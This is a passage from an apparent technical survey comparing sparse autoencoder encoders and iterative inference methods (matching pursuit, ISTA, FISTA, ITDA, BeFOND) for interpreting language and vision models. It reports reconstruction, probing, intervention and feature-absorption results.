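In an ordinary SAE, training adjusts an atom only when its latent fires. If a latent died early in training, its atom still points in roughly the same direction as it did then, unless training included a procedure for dead latents. ISTA doesn't use the encoder, so it can give such an atom a nonzero coefficient whenever this reduces the error.

That may be what happened on Pythia, where the share of dead latents fell by 28.5 percentage points with no change to the dictionary. More atoms were in use, but there is no reason to assume the additional ones correspond to features. A fall in dead latents is more encouraging when researchers retrain the dictionary, because the atoms can then adapt to the inputs they fire on.

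The splitting measure is also hard to interpret, because a small gain from a second latent could mean either that the first latent captures the whole concept or that neither predicts it well. On Gemma the gain fell from 0.032 to 0.001, and we would need the F1 scores themselves to tell which explanation is right.

### Probes and interventions

Vafaii and colleagues summarize further, less favorable results from the same study. Extra ISTA updates improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed their sparse probing scores. For these SAEs, the more accurate codes contained little additional information about the concepts in the probing tests.

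Replacing the encoder with non-amortized inference, which solves for each input's latent activations from scratch, sometimes made the results worse. It increased splitting for a TopK SAE on Gemma and the share of dead latents for a standard ReLU SAE on Pythia. If the shared encoder were the only cause of these faults, removing it should have reduced them.

Both results could come from ordinary optimization on an imperfect dictionary. Suppose a feature's true direction lies halfway between two learned atoms that are 30° apart. If the feature is present at strength 1, the better single atom leaves a squared error of 0.07, while using 0.52 units of each atom leaves no error. With a small enough penalty, ISTA will use both atoms and split the feature between them. A latent can also go dead because other atoms always reconstruct its inputs at a lower loss, in which case it may have been redundant.

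The intervention tests are more encouraging. On Pythia-160M, Sun and colleagues found that semi-amortized and non-amortized inference made interventions on latents more selective, meaning that they changed the probe result for the intended concept with less effect on probes for other concepts. Scores also generally improved in tests that intervened while the model was generating text. These tests bear more directly on whether the codes are meaningful, because better reconstruction doesn't by definition raise their scores. But Pythia is also the model with the implausible baseline, so the intervention results need checking against an encoder that is known to work.

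Replacing the encoder while keeping L0 the same can show that the original encoder reconstructed activations less accurately than the decoder allowed. Gradient pursuit on Gemma-2-9B is the cleanest example, and the improvement there was small. Lower reconstruction error doesn't show that the improvement is meaningful, because a wrong latent that happens to fit the activation can reduce error just as a correct one does. If a safety-relevant latent fires only after the swap, an auditor still needs labeled examples or an intervention to tell whether it is correct.

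### LocA-SAE, a compromise with several encoders

Solving for each code separately takes a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues also propose a one-pass alternative, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It divides the latents into groups, each with its own encoder and its own limit on how many latents can fire. All the groups share one dictionary.

The grouping depends on how varied a latent's inputs are. For latent j, the method takes every activation on which the latent fires, rescales each to length one and averages them to get a vector μⱼ. The angular variance is

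AVarⱼ = 1 − ‖μⱼ‖

If the latent fires only on activations that point the same way, the average has length 1 and the angular variance is 0. If it fires equally often on two perpendicular directions, the average has length 0.71 and the variance is 0.29. Sun and colleagues treat a high variance as a sign that the latent mixes several concepts.

Angular variance is only a rough guide to whether a latent represents a single concept. An activation usually contains dozens of features, so a latent for one clear concept can fire on very different activations if the concept appears in many contexts. A latent for a common word might have a higher angular variance than one that mixes two rare but similar concepts.

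In the version the summary describes, LocA-SAE starts with an ordinary SAE, sorts its latents by angular variance into eight groups and copies the existing encoder weights into the new encoders. Training then continues with limits of 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 latents for the groups, 26 in total. Because of this further training, LocA-SAE is no longer a pure encoder swap.

The separate encoders may add less than they appear to. An ordinary encoder already has its own row of weights for each latent, so if each group's encoder is a single layer that computes only that group's latents, the eight encoders side by side form an ordinary encoder. The main difference would then be that latents compete only within their group. Such a model still can't explain away overlapping features, and O'Neill and colleagues' theorem still applies to it.

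Separate limits protect some weak latents, which no longer have to outrank every strong latent in the dictionary. This could explain why the summary reports no dead latents for LocA-SAE on Pythia. However, each group gets its places even when the activation contains none of its features. The last group, for example, always gets one place.

On Pythia, LocA-SAE had a normalized error of 0.427, about five times that of the semi-amortized TopK SAE. Its F1 gain from a second latent was 0.013, compared with 0.036. On Gemma it again had no dead latents, but Vafaii and colleagues note that it predicted concepts less well than the standard SAE on the same probes.

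## Dictionaries trained with matching pursuit

Replacing the encoder after training doesn't change the atoms, which were learned with the old encoder. For MP-SAE, Costa and colleagues trained the dictionary and the pursuit together. They published a small study of handwritten digits and a longer paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Both report better reconstruction than one-pass SAEs. It is less clear whether the latents are also better, especially for language models.

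### How an MP-SAE learns

In an MP-SAE, each pursuit step is a layer that passes its residual to the next layer. The training loss is the squared length of the residual after the last layer. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, because the number of steps limits the number of active latents.

The choice of atom provides no gradient, since a tiny change to the atoms almost always leaves the same one with the highest score. Gradients flow through the scores and subtractions. A training update turns the last atom picked toward the residual that remains after its subtraction, by an amount proportional to its coefficient. Updates to earlier atoms also depend on how later steps change the residual. An atom that the encoder never picks gets no gradient.

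An MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights, so it has about half the parameters of an ordinary SAE with the same dictionary. Unlike the trained encoder in the earlier three-atom example, it also can't learn detectors that ignore overlapping atoms, so it relies on subtraction.

Users can change the number of steps after training. A longer run starts with the same picks as a shorter one, and no extra step can increase the error, which one-pass encoders don't guarantee. In the three-atom example, the activation was one unit of d₁ and half a unit of d₃. An encoder that uses the atoms as detectors has a squared error of 0.25 with one slot, 0.89 with two and 0.64 with three, because it counts the overlap between d₁ and d₂ twice. Matching pursuit has an error of 0.25 after one step and zero after two.

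*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern on DINOv2, a vision model. When the SAEs used more latents than in training, the error of TopK SAEs often rose and that of ReLU SAEs leveled off, while the MP-SAE's error kept falling. The continued improvement is useful because the right number of latents is unknown.

### The case against one-pass encoders

A one-pass encoder detects features most reliably when their directions are nearly perpendicular. According to Costa and colleagues, training therefore pushes the dictionary's atoms apart, even if the model's features overlap. Consistent with this, most pairs of atoms in their one-pass SAEs had an overlap close to zero, while their MP-SAE dictionaries contained many more overlapping pairs.

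The longer paper is mainly about hierarchies. Earlier research on language models had found that the direction for a general concept, such as "animal", tends to be perpendicular to the directions that distinguish its subtypes, such as "dog" and "cat", though the subtype directions may overlap. The paper calls this arrangement conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit seems suited to it because subtracting the general concept leaves the subtypes' scores unchanged.

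The paper also argues that some features are accessible only nonlinearly. Each score is a linear function of the residual, but the residual depends on the earlier picks. A late pick can therefore detect something that no single projection of the activation reveals, such as the half unit of d₃ in the earlier four-atom example.

These arguments support explaining away in general, which ISTA and other non-greedy methods also do. They don't show whether training will find the right atoms.

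### Strokes and whole digits

In the smaller study, Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE and ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs directly on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. MP-SAE reconstructed the digits best at every sparsity level they tried. With 10 latents per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others plateaued.

They then examined dictionaries of 1,000 atoms trained with 10 latents per image. The atoms that MP-SAE used most often looked like pen strokes, and those with the largest average coefficients looked like clean, complete digits. None of the one-pass SAEs showed this division. The ReLU SAE learned mostly whole digits and the others mostly strokes. For one image of a zero with an extra stroke inside it, MP-SAE captured the overall shape with two atoms and used the rest to refine the outline.

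Costa and colleagues interpret this progression from coarse to fine as a hierarchy. The order is weak evidence for a hierarchy, since matching pursuit always picks the atom with the largest score and so tends to assign large coefficients first. The whole-digit atoms are more interesting because the algorithm doesn't require the dictionary to contain any.

They also measured overlap with the Babel function, which adds up each atom's overlaps with the r atoms most similar to it and takes the highest total in the dictionary. MP-SAE's dictionary had more overlap than the others, but the atoms it used together on one image had less. The lower overlap within an image is also partly a result of the algorithm, since explaining away makes the encoder less likely to pick similar atoms together, whether or not their features are present.

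### A tree of twenty concepts

*From Flat to Hierarchical* ran a test with known answers, using 20 artificial concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Every example contained exactly one parent, and 36% also contained one of that parent's children, for an average of 1.36 concepts per example. The experimenters varied the overlap between concepts at the same level and ran each setting ten times.

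| Overlap within a level | MP-SAE | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | recovered every concept | mixed children with their parents | sometimes separated them, but distorted the siblings |
| 0.3 | recovered every concept | same fault, but captured some of the overlap | inconsistent, and missed the overlap |
| 0.6 | kept the hierarchy and part of the overlap | captured part of the overlap | missed the overlap |
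| 0.9 | kept the hierarchy but lost the overlap | captured some overlap between children | degraded |

MP-SAE did best when the concepts overlapped little. At an overlap of 0.9, it failed to learn the correlated directions, although the paper gives correlated features as one of the main reasons for using it.

Using as many dimensions as concepts also limits what the test can show about superposition. A one-pass encoder with suitable weights could have recovered every code exactly, so its failures came from what it learned during training. The training conditions were also unequal. The one-pass SAEs had to average 1.36 latents, which rewarded merging a child with its parent to save a latent. MP-SAE had no such target and could continue until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or it stopped finding new atoms.

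### Four vision models

The paper next trained SAEs on the final layers of four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), using the 1.3 million images in ImageNet. Each dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. On all four models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at similar sparsity. The paper trained only one SAE for each combination of model, method and sparsity level, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the result held across all four models.

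It also measured how varied the combinations of latents were, using the effective rank of the table that records which latents fire together. A high rank means the SAE uses many different combinations. MP-SAE's rank rose steadily as it used more latents, while the one-pass SAEs' rank soon leveled off. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that MP-SAE separates structure in the representation. But an encoder that used its later steps to fit noise would also produce many different combinations, so a rising rank doesn't establish that the extra latents are meaningful.

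### Concepts shared by images and captions

The clearest example of something only MP-SAE found comes from models that place images and captions in the same space. One-pass SAEs trained on such models tend to learn separate latents for the two, even for the same subject. The paper trained SAEs on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from the COCO dataset, with five latents per input, and gave each latent a modality score:

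average activation on images / (average on images + average on captions)

A score near 1 means the latent fires mainly for images, and a score near 0 means it fires mainly for captions. On CLIP, most latents in the one-pass SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many in MP-SAE scored in between. The paper found similar results on SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. It attributes them to early steps removing what is specific to images or captions, so that later steps can find what the two share.

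A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a latent represents a shared concept. A latent could get that score by firing for pictures of zebras and captions about kitchens, or by fitting only leftover noise in both pictures and captions.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested MP-SAE on artificial data in which they knew which concepts images and text shared. When each shared concept had the same direction for images and text, the plain MP-SAE explained at least 99% of the variance but failed to recover the concepts, scoring 0.29 out of 1 for matching their true pattern of use. Adding a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar codes raised the score to 0.52 and reduced the average distance between the learned and true atoms from 0.40 to 0.18.

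With this reward, Dhimoïla and colleagues also found shared latents in six real vision-language models. Removing the latents specific to images or text didn't harm the models' ability to match images with captions. Matching pursuit can therefore learn shared concepts that matter to a model, but the strongest evidence comes from a version that used paired data.

### A larger test on text

*From Flat to Hierarchical* includes only a preliminary test on language, using a four-layer model with about a million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The SAEs had four latents per dimension and used 100 of them per activation. A model of that size with the usual proportions has at most about 150 dimensions, so at least one latent in six would have been active, which is not very sparse. MP-SAE again had a more overlapping dictionary. It also kept improving with extra steps, but only after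 enough training. The paper didn't test whether the latents matched labeled concepts.

In December 2025, one of SynthSAEBench's developers ran a more informative test, comparing three MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the same 300 million tokens of text. Two of the MP-SAEs stopped when the residual was small enough or when they reached a step limit. One averaged about 85 latents per activation and the other about 265. The third MP-SAE always took 85 steps. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were trained at the same two sparsity levels.

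The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best at both levels, and the Matryoshka SAEs did worst. None of the MP-SAEs had dead latents, even without a special procedure to prevent them. But in sparse probing across more than 100 datasets, every MP-SAE did notably worse than the one-pass SAEs, both with one latent per probe and with 16. The MP-SAEs also did worse on feature absorption, covered in a later section.

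The developer concluded that MP-SAEs are interesting for research on new methods but shouldn't be the first choice for interpreting language models. They also warned that the analysis was not rigorous, as it covered one layer of one model with only a few training runs. Two standard tests that intervene on latents were too slow to run on MP-SAEs, so the results don't measure how well the latents work for changing a model's behavior.

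The atoms started with length one, but their length wasn't fixed, and in the MP-SAEs with fewer latents they became shorter for unexplained reasons. An atom of length 0.9 gets 0.9 times the score of a unit-length atom in the same direction, and the encoder then subtracts that score times the shortened atom, so one step removes only 81% of the residual's component in that direction. The remaining 19% can lead the encoder to pick the same atom again, and the residual is no longer guaranteed to be perpendicular to the latest atom. The developer didn't know whether this change was a harmful shortcut or a useful way to limit interference.

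### Training time

The MP-SAEs with a variable number of steps took about a day to train on an Nvidia H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Without a step limit and a suitable error threshold, training could easily take more than 100 hours. The version fixed at 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the variable version and reconstructed slightly better, so the developer recommends fixing the number of steps.

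Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens software library, warns that MP-SAEs can easily be 10 to 100 times slower to train and use than ordinary SAEs. The library's version is faster than the original code, but its developers have not been able to match the speed of a one-pass SAE.

Storing the overlaps between atoms, as described earlier, could help even though the dictionary changes during training. For a batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma-2-2B, 85 steps with 32,768 atoms take about 26 trillion multiplications. Calculating all the overlaps takes about 2.5 trillion, after which the later steps need relatively few. A program could therefore recalculate the overlaps after every dictionary update and still need only about a tenth of the multiplications. The steps would still have to run in order, so the speedup would probably be less than tenfold.

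### Better predictions on Qwen3-4B

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, trained MP-SAEs on a larger language model, Qwen3-4B, and on CLIP. The comparison included a TopK SAE and IHT-SAE, an iterative but non-greedy method that adjusts all the coefficients together and then keeps only the largest ones. Each method used up to 32 latents and a dictionary with four atoms per dimension. The table averages three training runs, and its loss columns show how much worse the model performed when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

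| Encoder | CLIP variance explained | CLIP added loss | Qwen3-4B variance explained | Qwen3-4B added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 updates | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 updates | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative methods clearly beat TopK and differed little from each other. On Qwen3-4B, MP-SAE added less than half as much loss as any other method, even though all the methods explained almost the same share of the variance. A few very large components probably account for most of that variance, so even a poor SAE can score well on variance explained by reconstructing them.

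Vompa attributes MP-SAE's advantage on text to these large components, because a greedy method can subtract them before looking for weaker features. Uneven strengths make the first pick more reliable. For example, if each feature is half as strong as the one before and no two atoms overlap by more than one third, the first pick must be a feature that is present, however many features there are. For equally strong features, the earlier guarantee covered at most five, even with overlaps of only 0.1.

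These SAEs trained on only about 10 million activations from simple stories. The loss results show that MP-SAE preserved more of the information the model uses to predict the next word. The loss results are better evidence than variance explained, but Vompa didn't test whether individual latents matched concepts.

### Why better reconstruction came with worse probing

Across the studies, MP-SAEs reconstruct well on both images and text. The studies mostly used different tests for the latents, so their results don't directly conflict. The MP-SAE papers didn't run sparse probing on real models, and the Gemma test didn't cover hierarchies or concepts shared with images. The papers also used a Matryoshka SAE as a baseline only in the artificial tree test, while the Gemma test included one throughout.

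The number of steps may also matter. The image-and-caption test used five latents per input, while the Gemma test used 85 or 265. Early picks explain the largest parts of an activation, but later ones may increasingly fit noise or features that have no atom, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected in experiments on synthetic data. Researchers could check this on the existing Gemma MP-SAEs by repeating the probes with only the first 20 or 40 picks. Higher scores would mean that the late picks had been lowering them.

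Another possibility is that a latent's meaning depends on the earlier picks. On MNIST, a stroke atom chosen after a whole-digit atom corrects that digit, so the same pen mark might need different stroke atoms after different digits. If something similar happens in language models, MP-SAE could spread a concept over many latents, each a poor detector by itself. Such a code could reconstruct very well and still be hard for an auditor to use.

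The shared dictionary may also be partly responsible. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) built a hybrid, the Matched Filter SAE, that also uses the same atoms for scoring and reconstruction. It scores all the atoms once, as in the first step of matching pursuit, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It therefore needs about as much compute as a TopK SAE but lacks matching pursuit's explaining away. Learned linear maps, one before scoring and one after reconstruction, let the encoder differ somewhat from the dictionary.

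On Gemma-2-2B, the Matched Filter SAE beat TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in probing on 36 tasks. On a broader set of 113 datasets, its lead was marginal, and a Matryoshka SAE matched it at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20. When Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues removed the two linear maps, probing accuracy fell significantly. MP-SAE has no such maps, so its poor probing results may come from the shared dictionary as well as from greedy selection. Training an MP-SAE with the same maps would help separate the two causes.

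## Other dictionaries learned without a one-pass encoder

Besides MP-SAE, researchers have trained other alternatives to the standard encoder on language-model activations. Four other studies tested the five methods below, of which only ITDA is greedy. The hidden-layer encoder still works in one pass, but O'Neill and colleagues' theorem about single-layer encoders doesn't apply to it.

| Method | How it computes a code | Greedy | How it learns the dictionary |
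|---|---|---|---|
| ITDA | matching pursuit | yes | copies activations that it reconstructs badly |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 100 gradient steps | no | gradient descent |
| Hidden-layer encoder | one pass through a deeper network | no | gradient descent |
| FISTA dictionary learning | 100 to 200 FISTA updates | no | alternates between codes and dictionary |
| BeFOND | about 10 updates of probabilities | no | gradient steps corrected for rarity |

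### Atoms copied from real activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built dictionaries without gradient descent. ITDA starts with a few common activations as its atoms and then goes through a sample of text one token at a time:

1. Reconstruct the token's activation by matching pursuit with the current dictionary, using a fixed number of steps.
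2. Measure the squared error.
3. If the error is above a chosen threshold, rescale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.

A lower threshold gives ITDA a larger dictionary and better reconstructions. The paper's text describes plain matching pursuit, but its training procedure refers to orthogonal matching pursuit, so it is unclear whether ITDA refits earlier coefficients.

Each ITDA atom is therefore the model's state at one token in one prompt, so it contains every feature present there, which could include the word itself, the topic, the style of the document and the position in the sentence. An SAE's atom is a direction that training has adjusted over many examples, ideally until it stands for a single property.

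Suppose a model has three features along perpendicular axes, and three tokens each contain two of them: A = (1, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 1) and C = (0, 1, 1). If the dictionary starts with A and the threshold is 1, ITDA adds B because the best reconstruction of B from A leaves a squared error of 1.5, and then adds C for a similar reason. No atom represents a single feature. To represent the first feature alone, a code needs half of A plus half of B minus half of C. ITDA allows negative coefficients, unlike an ordinary SAE, but this code is hard to interpret.

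ITDA has an advantage for rare properties because it can add an atom after a single badly reconstructed token, while an SAE usually needs many examples to learn one. The rare property is then in the dictionary, but mixed with everything else present at that token.

### Reading an atom's label

ITDA labels each atom with its source token and prompt, which a researcher can read before doing any analysis. Leask and colleagues examined a dictionary of 17,939 atoms from layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B and chose three latents as interesting examples.

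One atom came from the word "How" in a headline about a television detective. Its latent fired most strongly on programming and mathematics questions that begin with "How", so it evidently responds to the word rather than the subject. Another atom came from the word "surprising", and its latent fired most strongly on a sentence about being astounded by goats.

The third label was misleading. It pointed to the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, but the latent responded to text about helping students. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether the word or its context matters. The evidence for the homework interpretation is weak, since the two strongest examples appear to come from the same advertisement as the atom.

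Full codes are harder to interpret because the reader has to work out what each atom contributes. For the word "information" in a patent for a camera system, the code used up to 40 atoms. The strongest came from a text about electronic imaging, others came from unrelated patents, and one came from a passage about pregnancy that also contains the word "information". These atoms plausibly cover the subject, the patent style and the word itself.

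### Cheap training, uneven reconstruction

Leask and colleagues say ITDA needs about 1% of the training time and data that an SAE does. They trained ITDA on 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs. The time saving was smaller in their GPT-2 Small timings. ITDA took 8 minutes on average and the SAEs took two to eight hours, so ITDA needed 2% to 7% of the time.

Because training took little compute, they could train dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer GPU, when the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters. They still had to run the Llama models to collect a million activations. Standard benchmarks would have required many more activations, so the evidence for Llama consists of selected examples, all from the 70B model. For the 405B model, they showed only that training a dictionary is feasible.

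ITDA generally recovered more loss than ReLU SAEs on two small Pythia models, but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B it was substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues suggest using ITDA on models where SAEs cost too much to train, and for comparisons between models, where the text labels help. They don't recommend it as a general replacement for SAEs.

ITDA's weaker results may come from its unusual dictionary rather than from matching pursuit. An MP-SAE uses the same kind of inference but can adjust its atoms, and it reconstructed Gemma-2-2B activations better than one-pass SAEs did.

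### A deeper encoder on GPT-2

Researchers have worried that a more powerful encoder would find features that make no sense to people. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They trained three models with 16,896 atoms each on 406 million tokens: a ReLU SAE, a model whose encoder had a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and a model that used the locally competitive algorithm.

They then ran an automated interpretability test on 500 random latents from each model. GPT-4o explained each latent from the ten tokens on which the latent fired most strongly and the output words that its atom promotes or suppresses. A second copy of GPT-4o tested the explanation on new examples.

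| Encoder | Normalized error | L0 | Dead latents | Median explanation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer (ReLU SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden-layer encoder reconstructed better with fewer latents, and its latents were much easier to explain, so in this test a more powerful encoder did not make features less understandable. The scores of about 0.6 are still low in absolute terms. If the latent fires on half the examples, a judge who always predicts firing has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

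The iterative method's lower score is weak evidence against iterative inference, because O'Neill and colleagues did not optimize the method for an experiment of this size and think poor training probably explains the score. They also say the hidden-layer encoder's advantage over the SAE needs further investigation.

A deeper learned encoder is still a serious option between an ordinary SAE and running an optimization for every input. For these sizes, the ordinary SAE's single-layer encoder needs about 13 million multiplications per activation, and an encoder with a hidden layer needs about 149 million, or about 11 times as many. One hundred iterative steps need about 2.6 billion if each step uses the dictionary twice.

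The method's main risk is that it may fail on unfamiliar input. In the synthetic tests, an SAE with an extra encoder layer failed on a new pair of features. The GPT-2 test used ordinary web text, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens in a language model.

### A FISTA dictionary on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried classical dictionary learning with FISTA, a non-greedy algorithm, on two language models. They used 2,048 atoms for layer 4 of Pythia-70M and 16,384 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They then trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets on topics such as occupations, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

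| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Original activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

The difference on Pythia is 0.17 percentage points, which is too small to matter much because it is about the same as the variation between runs for the original activations. The training set was also only 50,000 tokens.

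The Gemma result is stronger. The FISTA codes beat those of a TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. They also beat the original activations on six of the eight, but by only 0.2 points on average. Although this kind of dictionary learning failed in the synthetic tests with thousands of features, it can produce useful codes with 16,384 atoms.

Unlike the probes that see only one or five latents, these classifiers could apparently use the whole code, so they measure how much useful information the code keeps. A code could score well even if it spread every concept over hundreds of latents. The original activations also scored very well, although their individual entries are not generally considered interpretable.

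The test also leaves out new combinations of concepts, where FISTA should help most. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they could test only familiar kinds of input. The dictionary and the inference method also changed together, so the Gemma result doesn't establish which made the difference.

Computing time may limit this approach. In the synthetic experiments, FISTA dictionary learning took about as long as training an SAE for dictionaries of up to 1,000 atoms, but up to 6,000 seconds for the largest ones. Starting from a trained SAE's dictionary can speed up learning. With 100 synthetic features, learning reached a good solution in about 5 rounds of updates when it started from a TopK dictionary, compared with about 50 from a random start. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 features.

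### How BeFOND infers features

Vafaii and colleagues published BeFOND in October 2026. It models each feature as either present or absent, and each activation as the sum of the atoms that are present plus random noise. For each activation, BeFOND estimates the probability rᵢ that feature i is present, starting from a prior probability that is usually low.

If the noise has variance s² in every direction, the evidence for feature i is

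[dᵢ · (x − Σⱼ rⱼdⱼ) − ½‖dᵢ‖²] / s²

where the sum covers every feature except i. The inner product measures how well atom i fits what the other features leave unexplained. The other term sets how good that fit must be to count in the feature's favor. In the basic version, the log-odds of the feature settle at the prior log-odds plus this evidence.

Suppose the dictionary contains two atoms from the earlier examples, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the activation equals d₁. The noise variance is 0.05, and each atom has a prior probability of 1%. If nothing else explained the activation, the evidence for d₂ would be 6 and would raise its probability to 80%. Once the estimate for d₁ is close to 1, the evidence for d₂ is −10, and its probability falls below one in a million.

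In practice, BeFOND also replaces the prior with its latest estimate at each step, so evidence accumulates and most estimates move toward 0 or 1. After ten steps, it keeps the latents with a probability above one half and sets the rest to zero. The final values therefore indicate whether a latent is present more than how much of it is present.

### Larger updates for rare features

Under ordinary gradient descent, the average correction to an atom is proportional to how often its feature is present:

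average change = step size × frequency × remaining error

With a step size of 0.1, the error in an atom halves in about 70 updates if its feature is present 10% of the time, and in about 70,000 updates if the feature is present 0.01% of the time.

BeFOND divides the update by the frequency. Both errors then halve in about 7 updates on average. The full rule divides by a matrix that also accounts for how often pairs of features occur together. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the full rule improves all atoms at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and the frequencies in the matrix match those in the inferred codes. Neither condition holds exactly during training.

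The correction doesn't add more examples of rare features. A feature that occurs on 0.01% of tokens appears in only about a third of 4,096-token batches, so its atom changes in occasional large steps, each based on very few examples.

The Adam optimizer also adjusts the size of updates, which removes part of the problem. In an idealized analysis, Vafaii and colleagues find that the remaining disadvantage is at least the square root of the original, so a thousandfold difference in frequency would still make the rarest features about 32 times slower to learn.

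### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and the iterative mean-field method on the same data. They also tested JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which were trained on far more text.

One test was probing with a single latent on 113 tasks. The other was RAVEL, which tests selective intervention. It tries to change one attribute that the model associates with something, for example the country of a city, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of the other attributes. These are the results for the largest dictionaries:

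| Method | Training tokens | One-latent accuracy | Selective intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.734 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| JumpReLU (Gemma Scope) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

The intervention result is the most important, because it shows that changing BeFOND's latents changes the model's behavior more precisely than changing BatchTopK's. BeFOND scored higher both at making the intended change (0.800 against 0.719) and at leaving other attributes alone (0.854 against 0.776). It had the highest intervention score at every dictionary size.

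BeFOND's probing advantage is modest. With five latents instead of one, it scored 0.817 and BatchTopK scored 0.814. The one-latent advantage grows with dictionary size. At 16,384 atoms, BeFOND's one-latent accuracy was 0.771, compared with 0.768 for Matryoshka. As the dictionary grew, BeFOND gained 0.018, while the one-pass SAEs gained only about 0.006. This pattern fits the rare-feature explanation, since a larger dictionary has more room for rare features.

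Vafaii and colleagues also report that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's one-latent score after about 6 million training tokens, over 1,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. Much of this reduction isn't specific to BeFOND, because BatchTopK nearly matched Gemma Scope with 50 million tokens. Both methods benefited from whitening, which rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction. The researchers estimated this rescaling from 500 million tokens. Counting those tokens, BeFOND used about 16 times less data than Gemma Scope.

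BeFOND also needs more computation per token than an SAE, and it currently takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. With 524,288 atoms, a one-pass encoder needs about 1.2 billion multiplications per activation, while ten BeFOND steps need about 24 billion. Sixty-four steps of matching pursuit would need about 77 billion, roughly three times as many as BeFOND, if each step scored every atom afresh.

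### Why this doesn't vindicate matching pursuit

BeFOND and matching pursuit both compute a new code for each input and use explaining away. Iteration alone can't explain BeFOND's success, because the mean-field method is also iterative and scored below every one-pass SAE in both tests.

BeFOND also differs from MP-SAE in ways that could matter a lot. It can withdraw support from a feature that looked likely at first, while MP-SAE can't reduce a coefficient after assigning it. BeFOND doesn't have to activate a fixed number of latents, and its learning rule gives rare features larger updates.

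The Gemma experiment didn't include a matching pursuit method. In the separate test on the same layer, MP-SAEs did notably worse than one-pass SAEs at one-latent probing, though the training data and settings differed. Applying BeFOND's frequency correction to an MP-SAE's dictionary would show how much of the difference comes from the learning rule. If the MP-SAE still did worse at probing, greedy selection or the lack of a refit would be a more likely cause.

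## Feature absorption under each method

In feature absorption, a latent fails to fire for its concept because a more specific latent fires instead. MP-SAEs did worse than one-pass SAEs on absorption in the Gemma-2-2B comparison, although their designers meant them to handle general and specific concepts together. Sun and colleagues report that per-input inference reduces absorption. Both results could be right, because absorption depends on both the dictionary and how a method computes the code.

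### The latent that missed "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered feature absorption while testing whether SAE latents detect the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found one that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe trained on the model's activations detected the S.

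The SAE had stored "starts with S" in another latent, which fired on "short" and its variants. This latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the atom before setting the latent to zero.

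Feature splitting is less harmful than absorption. In another SAE, one latent detected words starting with a lowercase l and another detected words starting with a capital L, and a researcher can describe both accurately. An absorbed latent, however, has exceptions that nobody would guess from the examples on which it fires most strongly.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

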